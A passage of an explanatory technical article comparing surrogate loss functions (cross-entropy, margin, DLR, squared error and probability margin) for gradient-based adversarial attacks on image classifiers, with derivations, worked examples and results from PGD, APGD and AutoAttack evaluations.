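# Loss functions for untargeted white-box adversarial attacks and their effect on attack success

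## The attack problem and why it needs a substitute objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph correctly until every pixel shifts by a few brightness levels. An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for such alterations. Researchers run attacks mainly to measure how robust a model is. Most strong attacks use gradients, as neural network training does. They compute the gradient of a loss function and use it to change the input so that the loss increases. The number of errors the same attack causes depends on which loss function it uses.

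### The threat model

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and keeps their order, so the prediction stays the same. The true class is denoted $y$.

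A threat model specifies what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls these the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any class other than $y$, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because a defence should not depend on its workings staying secret, which is also why cryptographers publish their algorithms.

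The attacker's capability is usually defined by a limit on the size of the change, as measured by a norm. This limit is called the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$; under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of a colour channel. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers face no such limit, but defend it because it makes robustness well defined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim, which specifies 90% accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ distortion of at most 0.031, and full white-box access for the attacker. The claim would be hard to test if any of these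 details were missing.

The untargeted problem is then to find an input $x'$ such that

$$\arg\max_i z_i(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values.

### Why an attack cannot climb the error itself

The 0-1 loss records attack success: it equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) write the attack as a direct maximisation of this loss, but note that it is discontinuous and that gradient methods cannot work with it.

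Suppose a three-class model gives an image of class 1 the logits (4.0, 3.1, 0.5). The prediction is correct, so the 0-1 loss is 0. A tiny change to the pixels then moves the logits to (3.8, 3.3, 0.5). The true class's lead has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, which is progress for the attacker, but the 0-1 loss is still 0. It stays at 0 until the lead disappears, then jumps to 1. Its gradient is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump, so an algorithm can't use it to decide which pixels to change.

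An attack can work without gradients by querying the model with trial inputs, but this takes many more attempts. For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) at $\epsilon = 8/255$, Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, whereas black-box attacks may well need more than 100,000 queries.

Gradient attacks therefore replace the 0-1 loss with a surrogate loss $L(z, y)$, a differentiable function of the logits that tends to rise as the true class's logit falls relative to the others. Most attacks use cross-entropy, which is also used to train most classifiers. The main alternative is a margin loss, which compares the true class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) describes a general procedure in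 which the attack gets its gradients from the surrogate but checks every point it visits with the 0-1 loss, and can stop at the first error. With this check, a bad surrogate can lead the search away from errors that exist but can't produce a false success.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard way to maximize a surrogate is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. Its $\ell_\infty$ form is as follows.

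1. Start at the original image or, more often, at a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Run the model forward to get the logits and the loss, then backward to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. The model's weights stay fixed.
3. Raise each pixel by a step size $\alpha$ if its derivative is positive and lower it by $\alpha$ if the derivative is negative.
4. Project back into the allowed region. For $\ell_\infty$ this just means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the range 0 to 1.
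5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If no error has turned up, restart from a new random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(z(x^{(k)}), y)\right)\right).$$

(The procedure goes uphill, so "ascent" would be the better word, as Gowal and colleagues admit in a footnote. Everyone says PGD anyway.)

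Taking the sign in step 3 discards the size of each derivative, so two losses whose gradients at a point differ only in length produce the same step from there. Two losses produce different steps only if their derivatives differ in sign for at least one pixel. A derivative of exactly zero has sign zero, so that pixel does not change, and if every derivative is zero, the step leaves the whole image unchanged.

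Restarts matter because the surrogate, as a function of the image, has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They compared the peaks by cross-entropy rather than by classification error, and found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar values. This was their main evidence that PGD solves the maximisation about as well as any gradient method will.

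### How APGD sets its own step size

PGD requires the user to choose the step size $\alpha$, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that its results depend heavily on this choice. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), requires the user to set only the total number of iterations. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed region, and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so there is a long early phase of wide exploration, followed by more frequent checks.

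At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss found so far. APGD also adds momentum, so part of each move carries over into the next.

All of these decisions depend on the value of the surrogate, not on whether the model's answer is close to changing. The loss affects only the direction of each step in PGD with a fixed step size, but in APGD it also determines the step size and where the search resumes. Changing the loss in APGD therefore also changes the step schedule, even when every setting stays the same.

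### Two budgets

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is part of the threat model, whereas whoever runs the test chooses the compute budget, meaning the number of steps, restarts and target classes. Carlini and colleagues separate the two, writing that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. They suggest doubling the number of iterations, and if the attack then finds more errors, the first run was too short.

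Mądry and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using adversarial training, which runs an attack such as PGD during training and teaches the model to classify the altered images correctly. They then attacked the model at a constant $\epsilon$ of 0.3, with cross-entropy as the surrogate. The total steps column is the product of the first two columns.

| Steps per run | Runs | Total steps | Accuracy under attack |
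|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Extra computation alone lowered the model's accuracy by nearly four percentage points. In the same experiment, switching from cross-entropy to a loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner changed accuracy under a 40-step, single-run attack by only 0.8 points, to 94.0%. These results come from one model, and the gap between losses is far wider on some others, but they show how easily a difference in compute could be mistaken for a difference between losses.

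The best way to divide a limited budget between steps and restarts is less clear. Gowal and colleagues say they don't know the right trade-off, and suggest as a rule of thumb tuning the attack with one run and then adding as many restarts as the hardware allows. Counting iterations can also mislead, because attacks differ in how much computation they do per iteration. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead count forward and backward passes through the model, which puts different attacks on one scale.

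### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Evaluations report their results as robust accuracy, a term with two meanings. Scionis and colleagues define it as the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under any perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term to Mądry and colleagues and defines it as accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack. Under the first definition, robust accuracy is a property of the model, but under the second it is a measurement that also depends on the attack.

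The measured figure can miss in only one direction. When an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can run the model on it and confirm the error. When it finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the attack may have missed it. So

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy},$$

and a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. Gowal and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security" for this reason. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, have a name for the gap, the model's obscurity to an attack, and found that it could be enormous: one ImageNet defence that kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation fell to 0% under theirs. The same inequality gives a clean rule for comparing losses. At equal budgets, the loss that leaves the lower robust accuracy is the better one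 for the attacker, because every error behind the lower number is real.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and occasionally a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model whose robust accuracy was provably at least 93.32%. APGD with cross-entropy gave an upper bound of 95.32%, and a combination of attacks lowered it to 93.96%, leaving a gap of 0.64 points between the bounds. For most large models, no useful proof exists, so only the upper bound is available.

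The combination was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled so that authors would stop tuning attacks by hand for each new defence. It has four parts, with the same settings for every model:

- APGD on cross-entropy, untargeted, in one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, a rescaled margin, with 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes that have the highest logits.
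- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change causing an error, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Targeted attacks are useful in this untargeted test because any wrong answer they produce counts as a success, and because targeting each wrong class in turn often finds errors that a single untargeted run misses. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where the others fail because of gradient masking, in which gradients are zero or misleading even though adversarial examples exist.

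Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. These drops have several causes, because AutoAttack changed the losses, the step sizes and the amount of computation together. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, now bases its rankings on AutoAttack, but AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues built other sets of attacks that matched or beat it on up to 10 of 13 defences under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

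## The losses, their gradients and a worked example

A surrogate loss depends on the image only through the logits. Its influence on an attack therefore comes down to $K$ numbers, the derivatives $\partial L/\partial z_i$, which give the rate at which the loss rises as each class's logit rises. The chain rule carries them back to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

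The vectors $\nabla_x z_i$ come from the model and are the same for every loss. The loss determines only their coefficients.

For cross-entropy, the margin, DLR, squared error and the probability margin, these coefficients always add up to zero. Each of the five losses is a function of differences between logits or of the softmax probabilities, and neither of those changes when every logit rises by the same amount. If moving all the logits together leaves the loss where it was, its derivatives must cancel. The true class's coefficient is then minus the sum of the others, and the gradient simplifies to

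$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} w_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Each term $\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$ points in the direction that increases the logit of wrong class $i$ fastest relative to that of the true class $y$. Choosing a loss means choosing how to weight these terms.

For example, a three-class model might give an image the logits (4, 2, 1), where class 1 is the true class. The probabilities are about (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). Class 2 is the runner-up (the wrong class with the highest logit), and its logit is 2 below that of class 1. The logit of class 3 is 3 below. The attack succeeds if either wrong class overtakes class 1.

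### Cross-entropy and the margin

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i ,$$

where $t$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. The derivative of the log-sum term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, and the $-z_y$ term takes 1 off the true class's entry. (*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) has the derivation line by line.) In the example, the loss is 0.170 and its gradient is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042).

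A rearrangement makes this easier to compare with a margin. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the same loss as

$$L_{\text{CE}} = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}.$$

The log-sum over the wrong classes is a smooth version of their maximum. Here it equals 2.31, slightly above the actual maximum of 2, so the true class has a "soft" lead $m$ of 1.69. Cross-entropy rises whenever this lead falls. The gradient of cross-entropy is the product of a size, $1 - p_y$, and a direction with entries −1 for the true class and $q_i = p_i/(1-p_y)$ for each wrong class. The $q_i$ are the probabilities the wrong classes would have if the true class were ruled out, here 0.731 and 0.269.

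The margin loss uses the actual maximum:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

The derivative of the margin loss is −1 with respect to the true class's logit, +1 with respect to the runner-up's and 0 with respect to all others. In the example, the loss is −2 and the gradient is (−1, 1, 0). Croce and Hein point out that this loss, unlike cross-entropy, is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. If an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, the maximum loss within that budget is therefore positive.

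The hard maximum makes the margin loss less smooth. When classes 2 and 3 have nearly equal logits, the margin loss pushes up only the larger one, and if their order flips after a step, the gradient jumps from (−1, 1, 0) to (−1, 0, 1). Cross-entropy would push both up about equally throughout.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, decompose the cross-entropy gradient in a way that shows how far it departs from the margin. Before the attack succeeds, it equals $1 - p_y$ times the margin gradient, plus terms that shift some of the push down the ranking. In the example this is

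$$0.156 \times (-1, 1, 0) + 0.042 \times (0, -1, 1),$$

which adds up to the gradient above.

There is also an exact identity between the losses themselves. Write $r$ for the runner-up. Since $\log p_r = z_r - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, adding it to cross-entropy cancels the log-sum terms:

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \log p_r = z_r - z_y = L_{\text{margin}} .$$

Here, the cross-entropy loss of 0.170 plus $\log p_r = -2.170$ gives a margin loss of −2. A targeted attack on class $r$ would maximise $\log p_r$. An untargeted margin attack is therefore the sum of an untargeted cross-entropy attack and a targeted one, whose target switches whenever the runner-up changes. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make this observation in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*.

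In the example, most of the margin loss's gradient comes from the targeted part, $\log p_r$. The gradient of $\log p_r$ is (−0.844, 0.886, −0.042), and the gradient of cross-entropy is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042). The two cancel on class 3.

### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

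where $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$ lists the classes from highest logit to lowest, with the true class included. While the model is still right, $\pi_1$ is the true class and $\pi_2$ the runner-up. Let $a$ be the true class's lead over the runner-up and $b$ its lead over the third-placed class. The loss is then $-a/b$, which lies between −1 and 0, and the quotient rule gives these derivatives:

- true class: $-(b-a)/b^2$
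- runner-up: $1/b$
- third-placed class: $-a/b^2$
- every other class: 0

With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the loss is −0.667 and the gradient is (−0.111, 0.333, −0.222).

DLR is the only one of the five losses whose gradient has a negative entry for class 3. Lowering the third logit increases the denominator, which brings the ratio closer to zero and so raises the loss. Croce and Hein describe the purpose of the denominator as favouring points where the runner-up is close to the true class and well clear of the third. Far from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for first place, the denominator can shift much of the downward push from the true class to the third class. The third class's share of that push is $a/b$, which is two thirds in the example. If the true logit were 12, the share would be 10/11, and the attack would mostly separate two wrong classes from each other.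 As the true class's lead shrinks to zero, so does this share, and the DLR gradient becomes parallel to the margin's.

The targeted form of the loss, which AutoAttack uses, needs a different denominator. If the target $t$ were the third-placed class, keeping the untargeted denominator would make the loss $-(z_y - z_{\pi_3})/(z_y - z_{\pi_3})$, which equals −1 for every correctly classified image and has no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore divide $z_t - z_y$ by $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$. The untargeted loss is also constant, at 1, when the true class has dropped to exactly third place, but by then the model is already wrong.

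### Losses on the probabilities

The squared-error loss measures how far the probabilities are from the one-hot label:

$$L_{\text{SE}} = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)^2 = (1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i^2 .$$

To get its logit gradient, use the derivative of softmax, $\partial p_j / \partial z_i = p_j(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_i)$, where the bracket is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. This gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{SE}}}{\partial z_i} = 2p_i\Big[(p_i - t_i) - \sum_j p_j(p_j - t_j)\Big].$$

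The sum on the right equals $L_{\text{SE}} - (1 - p_y)$, so the derivative is $-2p_y L_{\text{SE}}$ for the true class and $2p_i(p_i + 1 - p_y - L_{\text{SE}})$ for a wrong class. In the example, the loss is 0.039 and the gradient is (−0.066, 0.053, 0.013). Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the sum, which only halves the loss and the gradient.

Cross-entropy depends only on $p_y$, whereas squared error also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Squared error is 0.037 if the two wrong classes split the remaining 0.156 evenly and 0.049 if one of them has all of it. Because squared error is higher when that probability is concentrated in one class, its gradient gives more weight to the runner-up than cross-entropy's does.

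*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) bases its Jitter loss on the unsquared distance. Omitting the square changes the gradient's length at any given point but not its direction.

The probability margin is the margin computed after softmax:

$$L_{\text{PM}} = \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y .$$

Its derivatives are $-p_y(1 - p_y + p_r)$ for the true class, $p_r(1 - p_r + p_y)$ for the runner-up and $p_i(p_y - p_r)$ for any other class. In the example, the loss is −0.730 and the gradient is (−0.228, 0.198, 0.031). The name comes from Xie and colleagues, but *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) had already used the same margin, with a squared-distance term, in its GAMA attack.

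Xie and colleagues show that this gradient is also a mixture of the untargeted and targeted cross-entropy gradients:

$$\nabla L_{\text{PM}} = p_y \nabla L_{\text{CE}} + p_r \nabla \log p_r .$$

The logit margin weights both parts by 1, whereas this loss weights them by the two classes' probabilities. In the example, the untargeted part contributes (−0.132, 0.096, 0.035) and the targeted part (−0.096, 0.101, −0.005), so neither dominates. Xie and colleagues conclude that the loss has the advantages of both kinds of attack. The identity is exact, but this conclusion still has to be tested empirically, because a mixture of two directions could as easily be worse than either.

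Under the probability margin, the gradient for each remaining class is proportional to $p_y - p_r$, so it shrinks to zero as the runner-up catches up with the true class. Among the wrong classes, the gradient is therefore spread out while the true class is far ahead and concentrated on the runner-up at the boundary. If the true logit in the example fell from 4 to 2 with the others unchanged, classes 1 and 2 would tie and the gradient would be (−0.422, 0.422, 0). Cross-entropy at the same tie gives (−0.578, 0.422, 0.155), which is split between classes 2 and 3 in the same ratio as before.

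### Shifting and rescaling the logits

Adding a constant to every logit leaves all five losses unchanged, so each loss's derivatives with respect to the logits sum to zero. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $c$ preserves their order and therefore the prediction, but only DLR keeps its value. Croce and Hein designed DLR to be invariant to both changes, as the decision is. Rescaling multiplies the margin by $c$ and changes the three losses that use softmax in a more complicated way.

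Scaling the logits affects an attack only if it changes the gradient's direction. The table gives the runner-up's share of the total gradient on the wrong classes' logits when the example's logits are halved, unchanged or doubled.

| Loss | (2, 1, 0.5) | (4, 2, 1) | (8, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| Squared error | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| Probability margin | 85% | 87% | 94% |
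| Margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DLR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DLR also splits its downward push in fixed proportions, with one third on the true class and two thirds on class 3. Cross-entropy uses softmax, which exaggerates the differences between large logits and flattens those between small ones. A cross-entropy attack can therefore follow different directions on two models that classify every image identically, merely because one has larger logits.

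Rescaling the logits changes the size of the margin loss's gradient but not its direction, so DLR's invariance to rescaling gives it no advantage over the margin loss when the attack uses sign steps and the arithmetic is exact. Croce and Hein object that an extreme rescaling "could in principle" mask the margin loss's gradients, but this requires numbers too large or too small for the computer to represent properly.

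The size of the loss matters more directly when an attack adds the loss to another quantity. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so they minimise a distance plus a penalty that depends on whether the image is still correctly classified. If the penalty used a logit margin, making the model's logits ten times larger would change the balance between the two terms. They instead use DLR with its sign reversed, which is negative only for a misclassified image and never exceeds 1.

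### How the weights change a step

In the example, cross-entropy spreads the upward push most, the margin puts it all on the runner-up, and squared error and the probability margin fall in between. The same order holds for other logits as long as the image is correctly classified. Squared error multiplies each $p_i$ by a factor that is larger for more likely wrong classes, while cross-entropy uses $p_i$ alone. Relative to the other wrong classes, the probability margin gives the runner-up at least twice the weight that cross-entropy does.

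With many classes, the push can spread very thin. ImageNet models usually have 1,000 classes. If the other 998 wrong classes all sat one logit below the runner-up, cross-entropy would put under 0.3% of its push on the runner-up. For a confidently classified image, the probability margin would put only about 0.5% there. Real models rarely have logits this even, but the example shows that the probability margin, which falls between cross-entropy and the logit margin, can be much nearer to cross-entropy.

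Two pixels of the example image show how different weights can flip the sign of a derivative and so change the step. Brightening pixel P raises class 2's score relative to the true class's at a rate of 0.5 but lowers class 3's relative score at a rate of 1.5. Brightening pixel Q raises both relative scores, at rates of 0.5 for class 2 and 1 for class 3. Each loss's derivative with respect to a pixel is the sum of that pixel's signed rates, each multiplied by the loss's weight for that class.

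| Loss | Pixel P | Pixel Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.006 | +0.099 |
| Squared error | +0.006 | +0.040 |
| Probability margin | +0.053 | +0.129 |
| Margin | +0.500 | +0.500 |
| DLR | +0.500 | −0.056 |

Cross-entropy darkens pixel P, while the other four losses brighten it. Cross-entropy puts only a small weight on class 3, but this pixel affects class 3 three times as strongly as class 2, so class 3's contribution is slightly larger. Brightening pixel Q would narrow the gap between the true class and both wrong classes, yet DLR darkens it. This is because brightening would shrink class 3's gap proportionally faster than class 2's, raising the ratio of class 2's gap to class 3's, which the attack is minimizing. The effect fades near the boundary, where DLR puts almost no weight on class 3.

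Sources disagree about whether spreading the push across classes helps. Xie and colleagues argue that cross-entropy explores several directions but has trouble concentrating on the best one. Yu and colleagues object that the margin and DLR losses discard some of the logits and may lose strength by doing so. Both have a point, since the runner-up isn't always the easiest class to reach. In the example, class 3 trails by more than class 2, but it would be the better target if small pixel changes moved its logit much faster. The margin would still give it no weight until it overtook class 2. The algebra doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks.

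### Confident predictions and vanishing size

Some of these gradients shrink quickly as the model's confidence in the true class grows. Let $u = 1 - p_y$ be the total probability of the wrong classes. Cross-entropy's derivative for the true class is $-u$, and the derivatives for the wrong classes add up to $u$, so the gradient shrinks in proportion to $u$.

For squared error, write each wrong class's probability as $p_i = u q_i$, where the shares $q_i$ add up to 1. Then

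$$L_{\text{SE}} = u^2\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} q_i^2\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{SE}}}{\partial z_y} = -2(1-u)\,u^2\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} q_i^2\Big).$$

As $u$ tends to 0, $1 - u$ tends to 1 and the bracket stays between 1 and 2, so with the shares held fixed the gradient shrinks in proportion to $u^2$. One factor of $u$ comes from the error $p_y - 1$. The other comes from softmax, whose output barely changes with its inputs when one probability is close to 1. Cross-entropy lacks the second factor because the derivative of the logarithm cancels it. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) shows this cancellation for a single neuron with a sigmoid output, the two-class version of softmax. The resulting gradient is proportional to the error.

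The probability margin behaves like cross-entropy here. Its derivative for the true class is $-(1-u)\,u\,(1 + q_r)$, with only one factor of $u$.

The next table lists the size of each loss's derivative with respect to the true class's logit as that logit increases and the other two stay at 2 and 1.

| True logit | Cross-entropy ($= 1 - p_y$) | Squared error | Probability margin | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
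| 2 (tie) | 0.578 | 0.453 | 0.422 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.066 | 0.228 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 0.000037 | 0.0058 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 12 | 0.000062 | 0.000000012 | 0.00011 | 1 | 0.0083 |

As the true logit rises from 4 to 12, the cross-entropy derivative falls by a factor of about 2,500 and the squared-error derivative by a factor of more than five million. This is mostly useful in training, because an example the model already classifies correctly needs little further correction, but an attack starts from such examples.

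*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) analyses cross-entropy in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong class. While the model is confident in some other class, the loss gradient approaches the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the target's, without being scaled down. It vanishes only once the model is confident in the target, when the attack has already succeeded. In an untargeted attack on a confident model, the cross-entropy gradient starts tiny and grows as the attack succeeds.

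A tiny gradient doesn't by itself weaken a sign-based attack, since each step uses only the signs of the gradient's components. In every row of the last table, the cross-entropy gradient puts 73% of its weight on class 2 and 27% on class 3. If the model's logit gradients $\nabla_x z_i$ were also the same, the attack would make the same move whether the true logit were 4 or 12. An $\ell_2$ attack that rescales its gradient to a fixed length before each step also discards the gradient's size. But an attack that uses the raw gradient with a fixed step size would hardly move on a confident model.

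This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic. Barron and colleagues calculate that in standard 32-bit code, cross-entropy's derivative with respect to the true logit rounds to zero once the soft lead $m$ passes about 16.6. In the example, that would take a true logit of about 18.9.

### Two classes

With only two classes, there is a single wrong class and hence a single weight, so the losses have nothing to disagree about except size. Let $t$ now stand for the true class's lead over the other class. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, write out two of the losses for this case: cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-t})$ and the margin is $-t$. Squared error becomes $2(1-p_y)^2$ and the probability margin $1 - 2p_y$, where $p_y = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. The gradients, with the true class first, are

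$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cross-entropy:} &\quad (1-p_y)\,(-1, 1)\\
\text{margin:} &\quad (-1, 1)\\
\text{squared error:} &\quad 4p_y(1-p_y)^2\,(-1, 1)\\
\text{probability margin:} &\quad 2p_y(1-p_y)\,(-1, 1).
\end{aligned}$$

With two classes, the gradients of all four losses with respect to the logits are positive multiples of (−1, 1). Dropping class 3 from the example leaves the logits (4, 2), and the multipliers are 0.119, 1, 0.050 and 0.210. Sign-based PGD would therefore follow the same path on all four losses, given the same starting point and step size, as long as rounding didn't interfere.

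The same holds for APGD. Each of the four losses rises whenever $t$ falls, so they all rank points in the same order. APGD would therefore halve the step size at the same checkpoints and resume the search from the same points.

DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. With two classes, substituting the second-largest logit would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified input, so the gradient would be zero. The targeted form needs at least four classes.

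## Why a higher loss need not mean a misclassification

An attack can raise its surrogate loss at every step and still miss an adversarial example that exists. Sometimes the model correctly classifies the input with the highest loss, so the attack would fail even with a perfect optimiser. In other cases the model misclassifies that input, but gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum. Restarts give the attack more chances to find the highest loss, but they don't help when the model correctly classifies the input there.

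### When the highest loss belongs to a correct answer

Suppose that an attack on a three-class model can reach only two outputs, and that class 1 is the true class. Output A has probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), so the model is right, though barely. Output B has probabilities (0.45, 0.55, 0), so the model is wrong. (Softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can come as close as one likes.)

| Loss | Output A (correct) | Output B (wrong) |
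|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Squared error | 0.653 | 0.605 |
| Probability margin | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Margin | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| DLR | −1 | just above 0 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy or squared error would choose A and miss the error at B. The true class has less probability at A, so cross-entropy is higher there. The uneven split between the wrong classes at B raises the squared error there, but not by enough to change the order. The other three losses are negative at A and positive at B. (DLR takes its minimum value at A, despite the tiny lead, because the second and third logits are equal.)

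Le and colleagues work out which values of cross-entropy settle whether the model is right. If it is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true class, so $p_y$ is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least $\log 2$. If it is right, $p_y$ is the largest of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1, so it is at least $1/K$ and the loss is at most $\log K$. Therefore

$$L_{\text{CE}} < \log 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{correct}, \qquad L_{\text{CE}} > \log K \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wrong},$$

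and between these limits the model could be either. With ten classes, the undecided range runs from 0.69 to 2.30, which covers every true-class probability from 50% down to 10%. With 1,000 classes it extends to 6.91.

Squared error has an undecided range too, from $1/2$ to $1 - 1/K$. The loss equals $1 - 2p_y + \sum_i p_i^2$. If the model is right, no probability exceeds $p_y$, so the sum of squares is at most $p_y$ and the loss is at most $1 - p_y$, which is at most $1 - 1/K$. If the model is wrong, some wrong class has probability at least $p_y$, so the loss is at least $(1-p_y)^2 + p_y^2$, which is at least $1/2$. With two classes, both ranges shrink to a single point. The margin has no undecided range for any number of classes, since its sign shows whether a wrong class leads.

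Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, provides some evidence that this matters in practice. It uses the loss only to decide which trial images to keep, so poor gradients can't explain a difference between losses. In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), Square Attack on the image classifier ResNet-50 succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin. With cross-entropy, the attack keeps any trial that lowers the true class's probability, even if a different wrong class gains each time. When the attack chose the leading wrong class partway through and targeted it from then on, it succeeded on 98.0% of images with cross-entropy.

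The median successful attack took 335 iterations with untargeted cross-entropy and 366 with the margin, so the choice of loss seems to have mattered mainly on the harder images. These attacks were black-box, though, and white-box attacks may behave differently. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin performed about equally well in PGD on most models, with the margin slightly better on some.

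### The argument for attacking with the margin

Adversarial training is usually set up as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower. Robey and colleagues argue that this setup breaks down when both sides replace the 0-1 loss with cross-entropy. They reason that cross-entropy (divided by $\log 2$ if computed with natural logarithms) is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so the defender can force the error to zero by pushing cross-entropy low enough. The attacker has no such guarantee, because the 0-1 loss can stay at zero while cross-entropy rises.

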